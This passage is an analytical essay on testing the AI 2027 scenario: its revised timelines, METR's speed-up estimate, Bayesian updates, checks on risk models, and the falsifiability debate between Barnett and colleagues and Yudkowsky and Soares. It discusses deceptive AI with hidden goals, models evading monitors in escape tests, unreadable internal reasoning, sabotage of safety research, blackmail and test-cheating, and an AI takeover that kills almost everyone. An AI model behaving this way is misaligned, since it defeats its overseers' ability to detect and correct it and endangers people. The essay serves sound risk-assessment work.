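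At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period between full coding automation and superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

All of these predictions concern events that come before claim 1 on the diagram. They are fair tests of the pace forecast in AI 2027, but a sceptic could have made many of them too. Narayanan and Kapoor had no reason to doubt that AI companies' revenue would grow. When two views predict the same event, its occurrence gives no reason to prefer either of them. Revenue of $20 billion therefore doesn't change the probability that Agent-4 deceives anyone.

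### The November 2026 update

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later since publication. The milestones in the next table differ, so it shows the direction of each change better than its size.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement is 2028 |
| December 2025 | The new model puts full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did |
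| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |

The April change comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The last and largest comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* defines a superhuman AI researcher as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Its forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

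Their biggest reason was a report from METR on progress at the AI company Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, says METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that from October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index combining many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the supporting evidence.

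METR also guessed that by October 2026, AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. This gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's own multipliers, such as the fourfold increase in claim 2, apply only to algorithms, which the authors think have produced about half of all progress. A fourfold increase in algorithmic progress therefore means roughly a twofold increase overall.

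The figure of 1.7 is more uncertain than its role in the forecast suggests. It assumes that AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed, a share that METR itself called a guess, according to 凤凰网. If AI accounted for half, the figure would be 1.45. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR estimated an overall speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9, which would put AI's effect between 1.08 and 2.5 if its share stayed at 80%. The estimate also covers only one company.

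Even so, the result is a serious surprise given the team's model. Less than three months earlier, the model's most aggressive version put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. If a rival model had put it at 40%, the result would favour the rival by at least ten to one, provided that METR's estimate is right. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong and list possible reasons, but reach no firm conclusion.

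This is the best evidence so far for claim 2, the link from automated research work to faster progress. That link was behind schedule in the February scorecard and ahead of it by November. This gives anyone who dismissed the scenario because of its slow start, or because titotal found faults in the first timelines model, reason to take its early claims more seriously. But a faster path to Agent-4 doesn't show that Agent-4 would have goals its developers did not intend. It raises the probability of the later claims only by leaving people less time to find and fix a problem.

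### Moving one node

Claim 6, that nobody can properly follow what the most capable system is doing, is easier to check than most of the later claims. In an invented example, an independent tester reports that new models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning than older models did. The new models also get past a monitor more often when the tester tells them to escape from a simulated environment.

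Suppose a reader had given claim 6 a probability of 50%. The reader thinks such a report would be 80% likely in a world where claim 6 is going to come true, and 40% likely in a world where it isn't. The new probability is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%.

If the tester had found that models were not getting harder to monitor, the same figures would have lowered the probability to 25%. Writing down both numbers before reading the report makes it harder to treat any result as confirmation.

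The change also lowers the probability of claim 7, that tests reveal the deception. If the company has an 80% chance of catching a deceptive system that people can follow and a 30% chance of catching one that they can't, the probability falls from 55% to 47%. Claim 5 should hardly change, because the tester told the models to escape, which tests their ability and not their goals. OpenBrain's safety team makes the same distinction in the story when it finds that Agent-2 could survive outside the company but can't tell whether Agent-2 would want to.

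The scenario is also more specific than claim 6, because in it OpenBrain replaces written reasoning with a richer internal code that people can't read. If the models in the example became harder to follow without such a code, the report would support the general claim but not this mechanism. It would count more heavily against the hopeful ending, in which the company regains control by making its systems think in English and reading what they write, because that remedy works only if systems need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

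### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Nobody can check claims 9 and 10 against past outcomes, the way an insurer can compare a model of flood risk with flood records. Jackson and colleagues write in their workshop paper that nobody can show a model is valid without testing it against outcomes, but the model is meant to prevent those outcomes. They add that a model has to support reasonable decisions under uncertainty, which is a lower standard than accurate prediction. Their workshop produced several partial checks but no agreement on how much checking is enough.

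The most direct substitute for observing a catastrophe is observing a precursor, a smaller event of the kind that would come before one. For AI 2027, precursors might include the theft of a model, or a system that deliberately does poor work on safety research. But Jackson and colleagues find that near misses are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, estimates of the damage vary widely, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part. The scenario illustrates part of the problem, since the public learns about Agent-4 only through a memo leaked to a newspaper. Workshop participants suggested an independent body to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation.

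Other checks are meant to find weaknesses inside the model. Besides sensitivity analysis, the workshop proposed a test based on Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among its causes. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist disagree about two steps. The optimist gives the system a 20% chance of having unintended goals and a 30% chance of escaping oversight if it does, so the chance of both is 6%. The pessimist puts each step at 60%, so the chance of both is 36%. Starting from the optimist's estimates, switching to the pessimist's estimate for goals adds 12 percentage points, and then switching the estimate for oversight adds 18. In the other order, oversight adds 6 points and goals add 24. Averaging the two orders attributes 18 points of the 30-point gap to goals and 12 to oversight.

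If goals still ranked first when other experts supplied the figures, the ranking would be stable, and the two people would know where to start arguing. But a stable model could still be wrong if everyone had left out the same step, and this kind of test would not reveal the omission.

Experiments can sometimes test part of a risk model. Companies already run trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with and without an AI system, and Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the results with the matching step in a risk model. A similar trial could test claim 2 by randomly assigning researchers to work with or without AI. To test claim 7, one team could train an AI model to have a hidden goal and another team could try to find it. Finding the goal would be only moderately reassuring, because Agent-4 is much more capable than any model that could safely be used in such a trial.

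Analysts could also compare several models that make different assumptions. If the models agree, confidence in the answer should rise, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters. Weather forecasters give more weight to the models with the best records. Models of AI catastrophe have no such records, so analysts would have to weight them by judgement or treat them equally.

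The November update shows how agreement can mislead. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their main model, filtered to match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
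| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the methods were independent. The first two dates depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the third depends on data that Anthropic published. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR's estimate is too high, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction. The authors also warn that staff reports may be too optimistic.

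Finally, Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a list of a model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and how much confidence to place in it. Workshop participants generally wanted new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system, to prompt a review, because a fixed schedule can be too slow. AI 2027 would benefit from such a list. The team changed its forecasts within days of METR's report, but readers have to work out for themselves what this means for claims 5 to 10.

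### Are stories of doom unfalsifiable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) think there is a more basic problem than a shortage of data. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, rather than AI 2027. The book argues that current training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences, which will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues think this theory makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They ask for such predictions, not for evidence from a superintelligent system, which doesn't exist yet.

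Barnett and colleagues object most strongly to how the book treats friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train language models to seem friendly, so the models' friendliness reveals little about what they want. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a colleague's homemade cookies might not be evidence of goodwill, since a poisoner would bring cookies too. They consider poisoning implausible without a specific reason to suspect the colleague.

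A rule of probability settles part of this dispute. If catching bad behaviour would make a theory more probable, testing for it and not catching any must make the theory less probable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has alien preferences, and that testers would catch it misbehaving badly 60% of the time if it had them and 20% of the time if it didn't. Catching it would raise the probability to 75%, and not catching it would lower the probability to 33%. The supplement to the book cites bad behaviour as evidence, including blackmail in tests and cheating at coding tasks, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to give friendly behaviour some weight.

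They can still say that the weight is small and shrinks as systems get better at recognising when someone is watching. A colleague with cookies is a poor comparison, because we know a great deal about people's motives from other sources, and nobody has trained the colleague to look generous.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the misbehaviour in the book's list looks human rather than alien, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter too. This is a good objection to the word "alien", but it is only slightly reassuring, because AI 2027 doesn't depend on alien preferences. The scenario describes Agent-4 as liking to succeed at tasks and resenting restrictions, much like an ambitious chief executive, and those preferences are enough for claim 5.

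AI 2027 is a partial exception to the criticism that doom stories can't be tested. It made dated predictions, its authors published the ones they got wrong, and its claims about automated research could have proved badly wrong by November 2026. If AI showed no sign of speeding up research by the end of 2027, the scenario would be wrong as written, though its authors could still defend a slower version.

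The later part of the story fits the charge much better. After the committee votes to continue, the AI systems behave well. They cure diseases and end poverty, and people mock those who had predicted disaster. To most people in the story, researchers seem to have solved the problem of controlling AI, until almost everyone dies in mid-2030. During those years, a sceptic could cite every peaceful week as evidence against the catastrophe, but a believer could reply that the story had predicted this peace.

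The catastrophe could still happen, because a competent deceiver would try to produce this situation. So tests have to come before claim 9, while people can still learn from them. In one such test, from the hopeful ending, researchers isolate old copies of Agent-4, ask each of them the same questions about its research, and compare the answers. Copies that were hiding something would find it hard to give consistent answers without communicating. A company could write down in advance how many contradictions it would expect from an honest system, and agree to stop if it found many more.

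Barnett and colleagues themselves predict that developers will make AI safe by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appear. They point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but are too weak to take over the world, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whatever works on weak systems must also work, on the first try, on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues' prediction is no easier to test on such a system than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

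AI 2027 includes parts of both positions. OpenBrain finds and patches problems in successive versions, and its systems pass through intermediate stages. But Agent-3 appears in March 2027 and Agent-5 in November, so the company has eight months to learn from its mistakes, and for part of that time it doesn't know whether its patches fixed the problem or only hid it. Both camps could estimate how many rounds of finding and fixing problems will fit between the first system that can deceive its developers and the first that they can't stop. Barnett and colleagues' argument requires many rounds, while the catastrophe in AI 2027 requires very few. Forecasters can already start measuring how long a company takes to find a fault in a model, fix it and confirm that the fix worked, and compare that with the time between model generations.
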